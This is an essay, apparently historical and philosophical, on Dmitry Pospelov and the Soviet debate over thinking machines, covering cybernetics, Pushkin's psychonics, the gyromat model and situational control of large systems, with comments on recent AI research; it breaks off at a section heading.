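# Dmitry Pospelov on whether machines can think and on the future of machine intelligence

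## The Soviet dispute over thinking machines

Dmitry Pospelov (1932–2019) was a Soviet and Russian mathematician and computer scientist who led the Soviet school of artificial intelligence. From 1968 to 1998 he headed a laboratory at the Computing Centre of the Academy of Sciences, first called the Laboratory of Large Systems and later the Laboratory of Problems of Artificial Intelligence. In the 1980s he sat on the commission that coordinated AI research across the socialist countries, and in 1989 he became president of the new Soviet Association for Artificial Intelligence. The historian Olessia Kirtchik gives these details in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023), which draws on the Academy's archives.

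Readers easily confuse Dmitry Pospelov with his namesake Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general and academician who won official standing for the field. In 1973 the Academy set up a Scientific Council on AI inside its Committee on Systems Analysis, and a year later an AI section inside its Council for Cybernetics. Germogen Pospelov headed both. According to Kirtchik, the country had thirty to thirty-five people able to lead an AI project in 1975. In 1986 Germogen Pospelov estimated that 250 people worked in the field, when the United States probably had several thousand, and asked the Academy for a full Council on Artificial Intelligence. While making this request, he told his fellow academicians that AI, taken literally, "does not exist and will not exist". The new council began work in 1987.

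This view was close to standard in Soviet AI, though it is an odd one for a field's chief advocate to hold. The reasons it was so common go back to a dispute over cybernetics that began in 1950.

### From pseudoscience to state programme

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched it with a book in 1948, and early Soviet AI researchers worked under its name. The first Soviet reaction was hostile and poorly informed. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), a Nautilus article by the historian Slava Gerovitch, traces the campaign to a January 1950 cover of Time magazine, which carried a picture of an early computer and the question of whether man could build a superman. That May the journalist Boris Agapov mocked American "thinking machines" in the Literary Gazette,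 apparently without having opened Wiener's book. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii then called cybernetics a "modish pseudo-theory". Philosophers accused it both of idealism, for treating information as something apart from matter, and of the opposite error, mechanicism, for reducing the brain to signalling. The *Short Philosophical Dictionary* still defined cybernetics as a pseudoscience in 1954, as Tatarchenko, Yermakova and De Mol recount in *Russian Logics and the Culture of Impossible* (2021).

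The military got its computers despite the campaign, but the engineers who built them chose their words carefully. They wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information". Even "logical operations" was risky, because a reader might take it to imply that machines think. Gerovitch (2001), in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, argues that this caution narrowed what people did with computers. Because they avoided any comparison between machines and organisms, specialists kept largely to mathematical physics and gave up on modelling in biology and sociology.

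Stalin died in March 1953. In August 1955 the journal Problems of Philosophy, which had printed some of the attacks on cybernetics, published a defence of it by Sobolev, Kitov and Ljapunov, three men from military computing. The defence came out in Czech as *Základní rysy kybernetiky* (1956). According to Nautilus, they argued that cybernetics worked and did not try to reconcile it with official philosophy. The same journal carried an introduction to the subject by the philosopher Ernest Kolman, published in Czech as *Co je to kybernetika* (1956). In 1959 the Academy founded its Council for Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, a radio engineer and admiral, and in 1961 the Communist Party's programme named cybernetics as crucial to building communism.

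Dmitry Pospelov later wrote a history of these years in a volume he edited with Yakov Fet, *Очерки истории информатики в России* (Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia, 1998). His explanation of the ban is more philosophical than Gerovitch's. He writes that Wiener's book went to the restricted shelves because Wiener had analysed organisms, machines and economies with the same schemes of control, while Soviet citizens were taught that the "higher forms" of matter do not reduce to the lower. Pospelov credits military scientists, supported by members of the Academy, with saving the field from the fate of Soviet genetics. He and Fet acknowledge in their preface that this is a participant's account.

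### What the official philosophy allowed

Dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy, taught that mind arises from matter but is qualitatively different from mechanical processes. Its adherents ranked the forms of matter in motion from the mechanical and physical up through the organic to the social. They held that each higher form obeys the laws of the lower ones but also has laws of its own, and that enough quantitative change produces a new quality.

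In a 1960 exchange in a Soviet philosophy journal, the two sides argued for and against thinking machines from the same doctrine. Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in, in *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics* (1961 in English), observed that a computer is a material object, so saying that it can think is not idealism. They also rejected the charge of mechanicism. Life came out of inorganic matter through growing complexity and yet does not reduce to it, and they saw no reason why consciousness could not come out of complex automata in the same way. They said that insisting only living things can think was the kind of geocentrism that Engels had ridiculed. They also sketched a machine with goals. It would take in data from artificial sense organs along with stored human knowledge, work out several possible programs for its own behaviour, and pick the best by some general criterion, such as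 the preservation of its own structure.

Their opponent, M. N. Andryushchenko, replied that not every increase in quantity yields a new quality, and that adding vacuum tubes to a machine only adds more physical processes. A living thing, he argued, must exchange matter with its surroundings to survive, and this exchange gives rise to needs and, in time, to goals and thought. A computer has no such needs and is safest when isolated from its surroundings. He also pointed out that a bee building hexagonal cells solves a problem of economy that mathematicians solved only in the nineteenth century, yet nobody concludes that the bee is thinking. Marx had said that the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect first builds the cell in the head.

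The example of the bee is the best part of Andryushchenko's reply, and it does not depend on Marxism. The same result can come from quite different processes, so a result alone is poor evidence of thought. But the example weakens the opposing case less than Andryushchenko supposed, because the machine that Borshchev and colleagues imagined does choose a plan before it acts.

### Thinking as the work of generations

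The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov (1924–79), a Marxist outside the official mainstream, had a deeper objection, which Kirtchik reports from a 1966 essay Ilyenkov wrote with two colleagues. He thought Western engineers had posed the question badly. He argued that the relation between man and machine is really a relation between people, which runs through the material body of their civilisation, including its machines. Intelligence likewise results from the social and material activity of generations and does not belong to any single individual, so a machine cannot have it alone. Presumably a brain that developed outside any society could not have it either. The objection had a basis in psychology as well as in doctrine. Before the war, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky had described child development as an essentially social activity, and his theory still dominated Soviet psychology in the 1960s.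 In a satirical story, Ilyenkov added that computers run on a binary logic free of contradiction, whereas human thought proceeds through contradictions.

The social argument is strong against anyone who hopes to find thinking in circuitry alone, but weaker as a case against machines ever thinking. Ilyenkov's premise that people become thinkers by taking part in a culture leaves open whether a machine could take part too. Yuri Lotman (1922–93), the leading figure of the Tartu–Moscow school of semiotics (the study of signs), drew a research programme from much the same premise. According to Kirtchik, he proposed in a 1977 article that a theory of artificial intelligence should start from culture, which he saw as a collective consciousness, and turn to the individual mind later.

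### Kolmogorov's case for modelling the mind

Ilyenkov was arguing mainly with the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. On 6 April 1961 Kolmogorov gave a talk at Moscow State University called "Automata and Life", which was planned for a faculty seminar but ended up open to anyone. He summarised it in *Письмо А. И. Бергу* (Letter to A. I. Berg, 1961). The argument rests on two of the letter's five theses. One is that systems made of a very large number of elements, each acting purely "arithmetically", can acquire qualitatively new properties. The other is that if we define thinking by function alone, and count as thinking any material system with which one can sensibly discuss the problems of modern science or literature, then we must grant that people could, in principle, create thinking beings artificially.

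The whole argument depends on that supposition, which a critic can reject. The Czech philosopher Ladislav Tondl (1963) raised this difficulty when discussing Alan Turing's similar test in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky*, a survey of the Soviet debate. He pointed out that somebody being convinced a machine thinks does not mean that it does.

Kolmogorov answered objections to the idea that machines can think. One came from mathematical logic. A formal system is a fixed set of symbols with rules for combining them, axioms and rules of inference. If it is rich enough, it cannot settle some of the meaningful questions that can be posed in it, and some people concluded that a machine must stop at such questions while a human mind goes on. Kolmogorov replied, in the text of the lecture that Berg, Kolman and Pekelis reprinted in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (1968), that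 this argument assumes a human being who can answer any question and calculate without limit. By that standard, people cannot think either. Another objection was the size of the brain, since the cortex alone has about ten billion neurons. Kolmogorov suspected that conscious reasoning needs far fewer. He remarked that a slalom skier processes more information in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of hard work on an idea.

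Kolmogorov was much less optimistic about the machines of his own day. His example was a music-composing program that holds several dozen songs in memory. Given four notes, it looks for songs in which those four occur in that order, picks one at random, copies the next note, and repeats the step with the latest four. If the program has to match seven notes, it will sing one existing song to the end, but if it has to match only two, it has so many choices that the tune becomes incoherent. Kolmogorov thought this modelled only the outward side of composing, because nobody could yet say how beings that want music differ from beings that do not. Kirtchik quotes him as saying that in practice he was "a big sceptic" about thinking machines, but that it was wrong to hide behind the absence of dialectic in the machine.

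Even this was sensitive. Kolmogorov wrote in the letter to Berg that he expected his theses to cause an argument, and that the magazine planning a popular version would listen if the Academy's president found it unacceptable. The magazine published it that autumn.

### The computer as a tool

Berg, by contrast, wrote in 1962 that machines do not think and never will, and that only the living nerve cells that make up a human brain can do so. In their 1968 foreword, Berg and colleagues supported this view by arguing that a machine does intellectual work only because people built it to a design, for a purpose, with a program. They said this was also true of a machine that writes its own programs, finds a shorter method than the one it started with, or builds improved copies of itself.

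Kolman answered Kolmogorov in a chapter of the same book. He argued that a machine produces scientific hypotheses because somebody programmed it to. Stretching the word "machine" to cover human beings, he said, is like calling dogs and chairs the same thing because both have four legs. If a laboratory some day grows a thinking device from living cells, it will differ fundamentally from a computer. He concluded that automata will always be derivatives of man, but he weakened that "always" considerably by allowing that science might one day describe sensation, emotion and will formally. He did not dispute that it was legitimate to suppose so, and asked only that people call it a hypothesis.

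Germogen Pospelov repeated the position in 1985, in a passage that Kirtchik translates. He argued that computers can produce the results that people reach by creative work because people have put their knowledge into them. In his view, the machine has no intellect of its own, and a chess tournament with a computer is really a tournament between programmers. This was a fair enough account of where the chess programs of the time got their skill, but it is less convincing about who has the skill now. We do not say that a pupil's teachers are playing when she plays chess, even though she learned most of it from them and from books.

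Two engineers, Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky, disagreed with Kolmogorov more carefully. In Tondl's summary, they argued that future automata will solve many mental tasks, but quite differently from people, and that the difference will grow as the machines improve. Tondl thought the history of technology supported this, since the first aeroplanes imitated birds more closely than jets do.

### "The Game"

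The sceptics' most vivid argument was a short story, *The Game*, published in 1961, the same year as Kolmogorov's lecture. Anatoly Dneprov, its author, was the pen name of a physicist and former military intelligence officer. In the story, a Professor Zarubin persuades all 1,400 delegates at a congress of young mathematicians to spend a Sunday in a Moscow stadium, sitting in numbered blocks on the grass. Each delegate receives a string of zeros and ones from a neighbour, changes it by a fixed rule, and passes it left, right or forward depending on the result. The narrator's job is to cut every number down to its first four digits. By the third hour he has handled at least seventy numbers, everyone is hot and bored, and a student from Saratov has given up and slipped out.

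The next day Zarubin asks whether anyone knows what they were doing, and whether anyone speaks Portuguese. Nobody does. He reads out a Portuguese sentence and tells them that they translated it into Russian. It means that great goals are reached through small but continuous effort. The people in the stadium had been working as a Ural, a Soviet computer of the period. The Georgian delegation served as the memory that held the program, the Ukrainians had the grammar, and the Russians had the dictionary. Only the last word came out as gibberish, because somebody had left early.

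Zarubin takes this to prove that machines cannot think. The people in the stadium went through the same steps as a computer and produced a translation, although none of them understood the sentence or knew that there was one. The steps therefore require no understanding in whatever carries them out. This part of the argument is sound, but to conclude that the machine as a whole understands nothing, Zarubin also needs the premise that a whole cannot understand if none of its parts do. A delegate called Golovin sees this at once and objects that nobody claims a single neuron has thoughts, since a thought is the joint product of many. He sits down after Zarubin asks whether the air over the stadium was then full of machine "superthoughts".

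Golovin gave up too early. Zarubin's missing premise, applied to a brain, would show that people do not think either. Zarubin escapes this only by declaring thought to be a higher form of motion of living matter, which is what he was supposed to prove. Golovin could have used Kolmogorov's thesis that large systems of simple elements can acquire new properties. But the thesis is only that they *can*, and there is little reason to believe that this stadium had acquired any understanding. When the student left, a nonsense word came out at the end and nothing in the procedure caught it. This is a weakness of programs with a fixed dictionary and a fixed set of rules, but there are many other kinds of program. The story also assumed a very capable translation program, since Kolmogorov thought at the time that faultless machine translation might be possible only into and out of Latin. The story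 does establish that a correct translation alone does not prove understanding. Kirtchik points out that it closely resembles the "Chinese room", the thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980, in which a man follows rules for handling Chinese characters without knowing any Chinese.

### Where the sides parted

Kirtchik divides the participants in this dispute into "dialecticians" or "philosophers", who did not believe that objective scientific methods could capture thinking or creative activity, and "cyberneticians", who believed that science could study and model it, at least in principle. They differed less over existing computers, since hardly anyone believed that these machines thought, and after 1955 few denied that they were useful. This division puts Kolman nearer to Kolmogorov than his polemics suggest. He denied that a machine would ever think,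 but he counted the modelling of mental operations among the achievements of cybernetics.

Dmitry Pospelov belongs with the cyberneticians, although one of his remarks could suggest otherwise. Kirtchik reports that in a 1976 newspaper interview he said no existing program could imitate natural human intelligence, which could not be reduced to logic or calculation. Ilyenkov might have said the same. But from 1964 to 1970 Pospelov ran a seminar with the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin. They assumed that science can study human thinking and that engineers can use the findings. In his 1998 history, Pospelov openly sided with Wiener's defenders against what he called the conservative philosophical elite. He agreed with the philosophers that logic and calculation leave out most of human thought, and took this as a reason to look for other kinds of model.

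## Modelling human reasoning or imitating its results

The other kind of model Pospelov was looking for appears in his 1969 essay "'Consciousness', 'self-awareness' and computing machines". On its first page, in Kirtchik's translation, he writes that the only way to make a machine better at creative problems, or to adapt it to an unexplored environment, is to "create within it a semiotic system of its external world". A semiotic system consists of signs that have meanings, so he was asking for more than a store of measurements. He does not say in that sentence whether such a machine would be conscious. His quotation marks around "consciousness" and "self-awareness" suggest that he was using both words loosely.

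Pospelov said in Literaturnaya gazeta (Literary Gazette) in 1976 that human intelligence does not reduce to logic or calculation, and that no program could yet imitate it. The same newspaper had mocked American thinking machines in 1950. Kirtchik only paraphrases his remark.

In his 1982 book *Fantasy or Science: On the Way to Artificial Intelligence*, quoted in Tarasov's tribute to him, *Artificial intelligence* (2020), Pospelov defined the field. AI research should study and model the human psyche in order to simulate it in technical systems, to solve practical problems "conventionally viewed as intelligent ones". Tarasov points out that for psychologists the psyche includes the unconscious as well as conscious thought, which makes this a very broad programme of study. The intended product is more modest. It is a technical system that performs tasks for which people need intelligence, with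 no claim that it has a mind. Soviet engineers came to call this an intelligent system.

### "Not yet" or "never"

Pospelov's 1976 remark could mean that machines will never think, or only that they did not yet think. If thought does not reduce to calculation, and computers only calculate, then no computer will ever think. But Pospelov was talking about existing programs, and "yet" suggests that later ones might think, although the word is Kirtchik's and may not be Pospelov's.

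Pospelov could also have held that thought cannot be reduced to calculation without believing that machines would never think. Everything in a digital computer is calculation at the level of its circuits, much as everything in a brain is chemistry, but a description at that level may be useless for explaining how the system handles a problem. On this reading, he was denying that a chain of deductions or a numerical optimum is a good model of thinking, which does not limit what a computer could do with a better model. Kolmogorov's thesis about large systems of "arithmetical" elements leads to a similar conclusion.

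Pospelov's later writing supports the same reading. His 1998 history describes the irreducibility of the "higher forms" of matter as a thesis drummed into Soviet citizens, and people don't usually describe their own premises that way. But by then the Soviet Union was gone and he could write what he liked, so this is weak evidence for what he believed in 1976.

Germogen Pospelov's "will not exist" was blunter, and according to computer-museum.ru's *Germogen Sergeevich Pospelov*, he regarded the term "artificial intelligence" as a metaphor. Kirtchik groups the two men together as people who saw a computer as a tool and not a thinking being, and she cites the 1976 interview as an example. But the interview, as she reports it, does not go that far. In his three statements, Dmitry Pospelov neither predicts a machine with a mind nor says there will never be one.

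"Not yet" fits them somewhat better, mainly because the 1969 sentence describes how engineers can extend a machine's creative abilities and mentions no limit. But an engineer can work for years on something he considers a metaphor, as Germogen Pospelov did, and the record does not show which of the two Dmitry Pospelov meant.

### Psychology for machines

Pospelov was much clearer about method. His seminar with Pushkin at the Moscow Energy Institute was on "psychonics", a word Tarasov credits him with coining by analogy with bionics. Specialists in bionics studied living organisms to build better devices, and specialists in psychonics were supposed to study the psychology of thinking for the same purpose.

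Pushkin (1931–79) supplied the experiments. He had spent years studying railway dispatchers, according to a former colleague's tribute in *Выдающиеся психологи Москвы* (Outstanding Psychologists of Moscow). Babintseva explains in *Rules of creative thinking* that dispatchers interested him because they had no ready-made instructions for most of their decisions. He called making decisions without such instructions productive thinking, and this was essentially his definition of creativity.

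He thought the Americans had skipped this stage. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written the Logic Theory Machine, a program that proved theorems by breaking each problem into smaller ones, and they presented it as a model of the human mind. Pushkin objected that they had done no proper experiments on human thinking. They had records of people reasoning aloud while solving problems, but he considered these insufficient. He wanted psychologists to discover the laws of thought before anyone programmed them. Simon may have had some sympathy with this view. Babintseva notes that in the 1960s Simon applied for a grant to buy a camera for tracking people's eye movements as they solved problems, though it is unclear whether any research came of it.

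### The maze model

Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, was the main target of Pushkin and Pospelov's book *Thinking and Automata* (1972). A small railway problem, which is not one of theirs, shows how the program works. A wagon of medicine stands at the closed end of a siding, behind a damaged wagon that blocks the way out. An engine is waiting on the main line, and a second siding is empty. The task is to send the medicine on its way.

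The programmer gives the General Problem Solver descriptions of the yard and the goal, a list of permitted moves, and the kinds of difference each move can remove. Suppose the program can either put the front wagon on a free siding or send off the medicine once nothing stands in front of it. The program compares the yard with the goal and finds that the medicine is still in the siding. It picks the move that would remove this difference, finds that the damaged wagon prevents it, and makes clearing the way a new, smaller goal. It achieves this by putting the damaged wagon on the second siding, then returns to the original goal and sends off the medicine.

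This is the maze model, which treats problem solving as a search for a path through a set of options given in advance. Each state of the yard is a junction, and each permitted move is a passage. The tribute to Pushkin traces the model to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike. Its weakness, according to the tribute, is that it does not explain where the maze comes from, and Kirtchik reports the same objection from Pushkin and Pospelov's book. People usually solve real problems without a logical scheme set in advance, and they rarely start with a list of options. In the railway example, the programmer had decided which objects mattered and what anyone could do with them before the program started, and making those decisions may be most of a dispatcher's work.

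The later history of American AI gives the objection some support. In his 1991 dissertation, Gerovitch lists five AI research programmes and calls the one built on the maze model "heuristic". He argues that the older programmes, including this one, ran into a crisis in the 1960s when researchers moved from laboratory puzzles to a wide range of real tasks. In his view, only a newer programme, which started from how people come to know things, was clearly progressing. But he also finds that the heuristic programme did best by engineering standards in the 1970s, which suggests that a poor account of thinking can still be useful for building systems.

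### What the chess players' eyes did

Pushkin's evidence came largely from chess. In the first half of the 1960s he gave players a position, asked them to find a winning combination, and filmed their eye movements. Their eyes kept moving back and forth between certain pieces. He concluded that a player first picks out the pieces that matter, then works out how they relate to one another, and so builds a model of the position. In his view, the mind starts by widening the range of possible solutions and considers many of them together, whereas the American programs narrowed the range and tested solutions one at a time.

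Pospelov helped to develop this theory. In 1967 he, Pushkin and the philosopher Vadim Sadovsky published an article on heuristic programming in Problems of Philosophy. Babintseva cites it for the view that programmers who want to emulate creative thinking should formalise how the mind relates the elements of a problem to one another.

Pushkin concluded more from the experiment than it supports. Eye movements show what a player is looking at, but not how the player is reasoning about it. A player testing variations one by one, in the American manner, would also look repeatedly from the attacking pieces to the king and back. The recordings do show that players concentrate on a few pieces and the connections between them. A theory that starts with a complete list of legal moves does not explain how players choose those pieces.

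### The gyromat at work

The gyromat was Pushkin and Pospelov's alternative to the General Problem Solver. As Kirtchik describes it, the machine would create a model of its environment, store it in memory, and construct the maze itself. Pushkin and Pospelov took the name from *The Magellanic Cloud*, a 1955 science fiction novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem that was popular with Soviet engineers.

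The gyromat has to work out the possible moves in the railway yard itself, without being given a list. It first picks out the elements of the problem, keeping the two wagons, the engine, the sidings and the line out, and ignoring the lamps, coal heap and platform. Next it establishes how these elements are related: the damaged wagon stands between the medicine and the exit, the engine can couple only to the nearest wagon, and the second siding is empty. These relations give it a language for describing both the present situation and the goal. It then works out which changes are possible and connects the resulting situations into a maze. It searches only after building this maze, and finds the same two moves as the General Problem Solver.

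The difference appears when the conditions change. Suppose another train fills the second siding. The General Problem Solver has no permitted move left and stops, but the gyromat can return to its model and look for something the model left out. If only the door of the damaged wagon is broken and the wheels are sound, the engine can pull out both wagons together and leave the damaged one at the next station. This route was missing from the first maze because the first model included neither the wheels nor the next station. Kobrinsky, in *D.A. Pospelov and the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Soviet Union*, calls the gyromat an elementary model of purposeful behaviour that can adapt to the conditions of the problem. The tribute to Pushkin is more exact, saying that creativity consists in forming the part of the maze that contains a path.

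To notice that the wheels are sound, however, the machine must already be able to represent wheels and soundness. If its designers supply a stock of possible elements and relations, they are still giving it options in advance, and a defender of the maze model could say that the gyromat merely searches through descriptions before it searches through moves. I think this is right, but a modest stock of relations can generate far more mazes than any programmer could list, and the machine can discard a maze that leads nowhere. The hard part is choosing the right relations from those available, and calling the process model-building does not explain how to do it. Pushkin judged the programming methods of Pospelov and a colleague, Yuri Klykov, "considerably closer" to human problem solving than the American programs, but he did not think that any existing logical scheme fully captured the mind.

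### Kaissa and Pioneer

Soviet programmers tried both approaches on chess. A group led by Mikhail Donskoy at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow developed Kaissa, which won the first world computer chess championship in 1974. Kaissa searched through moves and replies, and its developers did not try to copy how people choose a move. Soviet AI specialists therefore tended to class programs like it as operations research (the mathematics of finding the best use of limited resources) rather than AI. Kirtchik cites a report by Dmitry Pospelov as an example.

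Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion and an electrical engineer, worked in the way the Soviet AI school approved of. He studied how a master thinks, described the master's game as a three-level control system, and in the 1960s proposed an algorithm for it. With mathematicians and government support, he tried to turn this into a competitive program, Pioneer. According to Kirtchik, he never succeeded, and he gave up only a few years before his death in 1995. He also proposed using the method to plan repairs to power station equipment in 1979, and later to plan the national economy fifteen and twenty-five years ahead.

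This looks bad for Pospelov. Kaissa won without imitating human thinking, while the program modelled on human thinking never competed seriously. Calling Kaissa operations research does not help him, because if success by search never counts as AI, it can never count against his theory. A critic can go further and argue that intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems by any method, and that resemblance to people is a separate matter, interesting mainly to psychologists.

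Pospelov's best reply is that chess suits search unusually well. The rules define every legal move and what counts as winning, so the maze is given in advance. A seaport has no complete list of possible actions, and its managers may not agree on the goal. Kaissa's victory therefore shows what search can do once somebody has supplied the options, which Pushkin and Pospelov never denied. Pioneer's failure is also only one case. Botvinnik may have described his own thinking badly, or his computers may have been too weak for a method that could work.

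Pushkin regarded chess as a perfect model of how dispatchers control large systems, and he drew much of his evidence from it. He and Pospelov can still say that people use the same mental processes in both, while machines can take a shortcut in chess. But they then have to accept that human-like reasoning is unnecessary wherever such a shortcut exists, and nobody in 1972 knew how many tasks had one.

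### Do trained networks build models of their world?

Researchers can now test Pospelov's 1969 claim, because today's networks learn from examples without anyone writing a model of the world into them. If he was right, a network that can handle unfamiliar tasks should have such a model anyway.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind in *General Agents Need World Models*. They considered an agent that can reach a wide range of many-step goals in an environment it fully observes, and showed that anyone who watches its choices can recover the probabilities with which its actions lead to different outcomes. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as making an event happen at most five times in twenty attempts or making it happen more often. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so the observer can vary the number, see where the agent switches,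 and work out how probable it takes the event to be. The recovered model is more accurate when the agent is more competent and its goals are longer. An agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action needs no such model.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reported a less favourable result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted their positions well. Then they trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on the planets, a task that is easy for anyone who knows Newton's law of gravitation. The network did poorly. When the researchers looked for a formula that matched its answers, they found an incorrect law of gravity, which changed with the sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits but for little else.

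Both results favour the 1969 claim more than they first appear to. The orbit network had only predicted the next position, and it failed when the task changed, which is where Pospelov said a machine without a model would fail. According to the theorem, agents that succeed at many different goals do have a model. But Pospelov also thought that engineers would have to create the model and that it would consist of signs, and the theorem requires neither. A model can arise through training, and it can be implicit in an agent's choices without resembling a description in words.

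AI mathematics is a harder test of the approach, and a fair one, because Pushkin's quarrel with the Americans began with a program that proved theorems. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that month, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

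If Pospelov's remark of 1976 meant that no program would ever do creative intellectual work, these results refute it. They count less against his account of what such work involves. Once mathematicians have fixed their axioms and rules of inference, every proof is a path through a maze that already exists in principle, but the maze is endless, so blind search fails. Mathematicians make progress by finding definitions and intermediate results that bring a path within reach, which is close to what the tribute to Pushkin calls forming the right part of the maze. A program that proves hard theorems must also have some way of doing this. Its developers trained it on a great deal of text in which people had written down their reasoning, so it owes much to human thinking, even though they did not first have to discover the psychological laws of thought, as Pushkin had demanded.

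## The limits of formal methods and the case for situational control

Pospelov designed his main method, situational control, for objects such as a seaport, whose managers, unlike mathematicians, have no list of axioms and rules of inference to give a program. He began work on the method in the mid-1960s, and his 1986 book *Situational Control: Theory and Practice* became its standard text. He called these objects large systems, meaning that they are too complex or too changeable for anyone to describe fully with equations. Kirtchik, who reconstructs his argument from the book, gives a seaport, a city, a transnational corporation and an ecosystem as examples.

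### What equations leave out

V. G. Kalmykov, an engineer in Kyiv, returned to the book in *Вопросы применимости методов искусственного интеллекта в задачах ситуационного управления* (On the Applicability of AI Methods to Situational Control, 2011). He lists six properties of large systems that the usual methods cannot handle. Each system is unique, so it needs its own control system. Nobody can formally state the purpose of such a system, a megacity for example. There is therefore no objective quantity to optimise, and the person in charge decides what counts as good control. The system also changes its structure over time, and people can describe many of its features only in words. Finally, some of its elements are people, who have free will and aims of their own. Kalmykov adds that the control system needs some means of "neutralising" this.

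The main difficulty in modeling these systems is that people react to the controls. If a port gives priority to perishable cargo, shippers will soon label more of their cargo as perishable, and a model fitted to last year's traffic will be wrong. Free will is a weaker reason, because engineers predict rush-hour traffic quite well without knowing what any one driver will do. Uniqueness is the weakest, because the Earth's atmosphere is unique too, and scientists forecast it with equations.

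The argument from purpose is better, though decision theorists have a reply to it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between risky options meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising some quantity. A consistent harbour master therefore has something to optimise, even if she cannot write it down. But the proof does not identify the quantity, and she also has to satisfy shipowners, dockers and a ministry, whose combined preferences may not be consistent.

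So the argument is mainly about what engineers can do in practice. Participants in the winter schools at Komarovo, near Leningrad, where Pospelov's circle worked out its ideas about large systems in the 1960s, reached a similar view. According to Kirtchik, they blamed the failure of full formal descriptions on complexity, uncertainty and the cost of computation. A faster computer would reduce that cost.

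### Rules that change the rules

Pospelov's alternative to the formal system was the semiotic model, which can change as people use it. A formal system consists of four sets: symbols, rules of syntax, axioms and rules of inference. As usually defined in Russian applied semiotics, a semiotic model has the same four sets, plus a set of rules for changing each one.

In a port, the symbols might include "ship", "berth" and "occupies". The syntax allows "the ship occupies the berth" but not "berth occupies the". One axiom is that a berth holds one ship at a time, so the program infers that no other ship can use berth 3 while an ore carrier is there. If builders lengthen berth 3 so that it holds two ships, the axiom stays in a formal system, and the program keeps drawing a false conclusion from it by valid steps. A semiotic model has a rule for replacing the axiom when the port changes.

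Kirtchik does not give this eight-part definition, but her account is compatible with it. She reports that Pospelov contrasted semiotic models with formal ones, whether symbolic or numerical, and wanted semiotic models to cover meaning and use as well as structure, partly so that they could describe a changing environment. In the abstract of *Semiotic Models in Artificial Intelligence Problems* (1975; listed in one index under the misspelling "Poepolov"), he wrote that AI now needed a theory of semiotic systems to play the role that formal systems had played at the field's start.

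He published that paper at the international AI conference in Tbilisi, which 220 foreign scientists attended. A Soviet participant afterwards described the American papers as "very specific, utilitarian, [and] without theoretical justification and generalization, but effective". Their effectiveness without a theory is a reason for caution about Pospelov's programme, which was still calling for one.

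Pospelov eventually named the whole programme applied semiotics. It drew on control theory, psychology and literary scholarship, including Lotman's idea of culture. Pospelov used Vladimir Propp's analysis of fairy tales and Mikhail Bakhtin's interpretation of Italian masks to describe typical characters and courses of events. Propp had shown that many different tales use a small stock of roles and actions, and a controller who faces a great many situations also needs a small stock of types.

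### Situational control, step by step

Pospelov called everything known about the object at a given moment the "current situation". The "full situation" also includes the state of the control system and knowledge of how to control the object. A rule has the form "in full situation S, decision U turns current situation Q into a new situation Q′". The complete list of these "logical-transformational rules" determines what the control system can do. The method assumes that someone can sort all the full situations into classes, one for each available decision.

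An invented seaport shows why this helps. Its controllers track twenty facts, each true or false, such as whether any berth is free, whether the large crane works and whether a waiting ship carries perishable cargo. These facts can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways, and nobody could write a separate instruction for each. But the controllers choose among only a dozen decisions, so each decision must cover about 87,000 situations on average.

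The procedure, which Kalmykov quotes from the 1986 book, starts when a description of the current situation reaches a block called the Analyser. The Analyser decides whether the control system needs to intervene. If it doesn't, as on a quiet morning with free berths, the Analyser passes nothing on.

That afternoon a ship full of oranges arrives. Every berth is occupied, and the large crane has broken down halfway through unloading an ore carrier. The Analyser passes the description to the Classifier, which assigns it to two classes, "perishable cargo waiting, no berth free" and "no berth free, large crane out of order". The first class fixes only two of the twenty facts, so it covers 262,144 situations, whatever the weather or the state of the railway.

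Next, the Correlator looks up the rules for these classes. One rule is to move a ship with durable cargo out to the anchorage, and the other is to send for a floating crane. If only one rule had applied, the Correlator would have issued the order at once. Because two apply, the Extrapolator forecasts the result of each. Moving the ore carrier would free a berth in three hours, while the floating crane could not arrive before the next day. The Correlator therefore orders the ore carrier out so that the oranges can come in.

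The Classifier or the Correlator may also fail to reach a decision, in which case a random-choice block picks an action with no major effect on the object, or the system does nothing. Pospelov evidently did not expect the classes to cover every situation. This default is sensible for minor problems, such as a misplaced barge, but not for emergencies such as a tanker fire.

The procedure also makes too little use of forecasting. *An Expanded Framework for Situation Control* (2022), a review by researchers at the University at Buffalo and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a similar loop of recognising the situation, predicting how it will develop, comparing it with a goal, and acting. The review traces this approach to the American strategist John Boyd, so the similarity to Pospelov's scheme is not evidence that he influenced it. It argues that a controller will usually need a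 prediction because the situation keeps changing between recognition and action. Pospelov's system forecasts only when it has several rules to choose from. When it has only one, it could order a ship into a berth that another ship has taken in the meantime.

In *До словника ситуаційного управління* (Towards a Dictionary of Situational Control, 2017), O. V. Malyshev quotes the hypothesis that designers can get all the information they need for the classes and rules by watching the people who ran the object before, "badly or not very badly", or by listening to their explanations. The method rests on this hypothesis. It fits Pushkin's studies of dispatchers, but it is a large assumption, because skilled people often cannot explain what they do, and a designer who copies them faithfully will also copy their mistakes.

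### A logic of near and far

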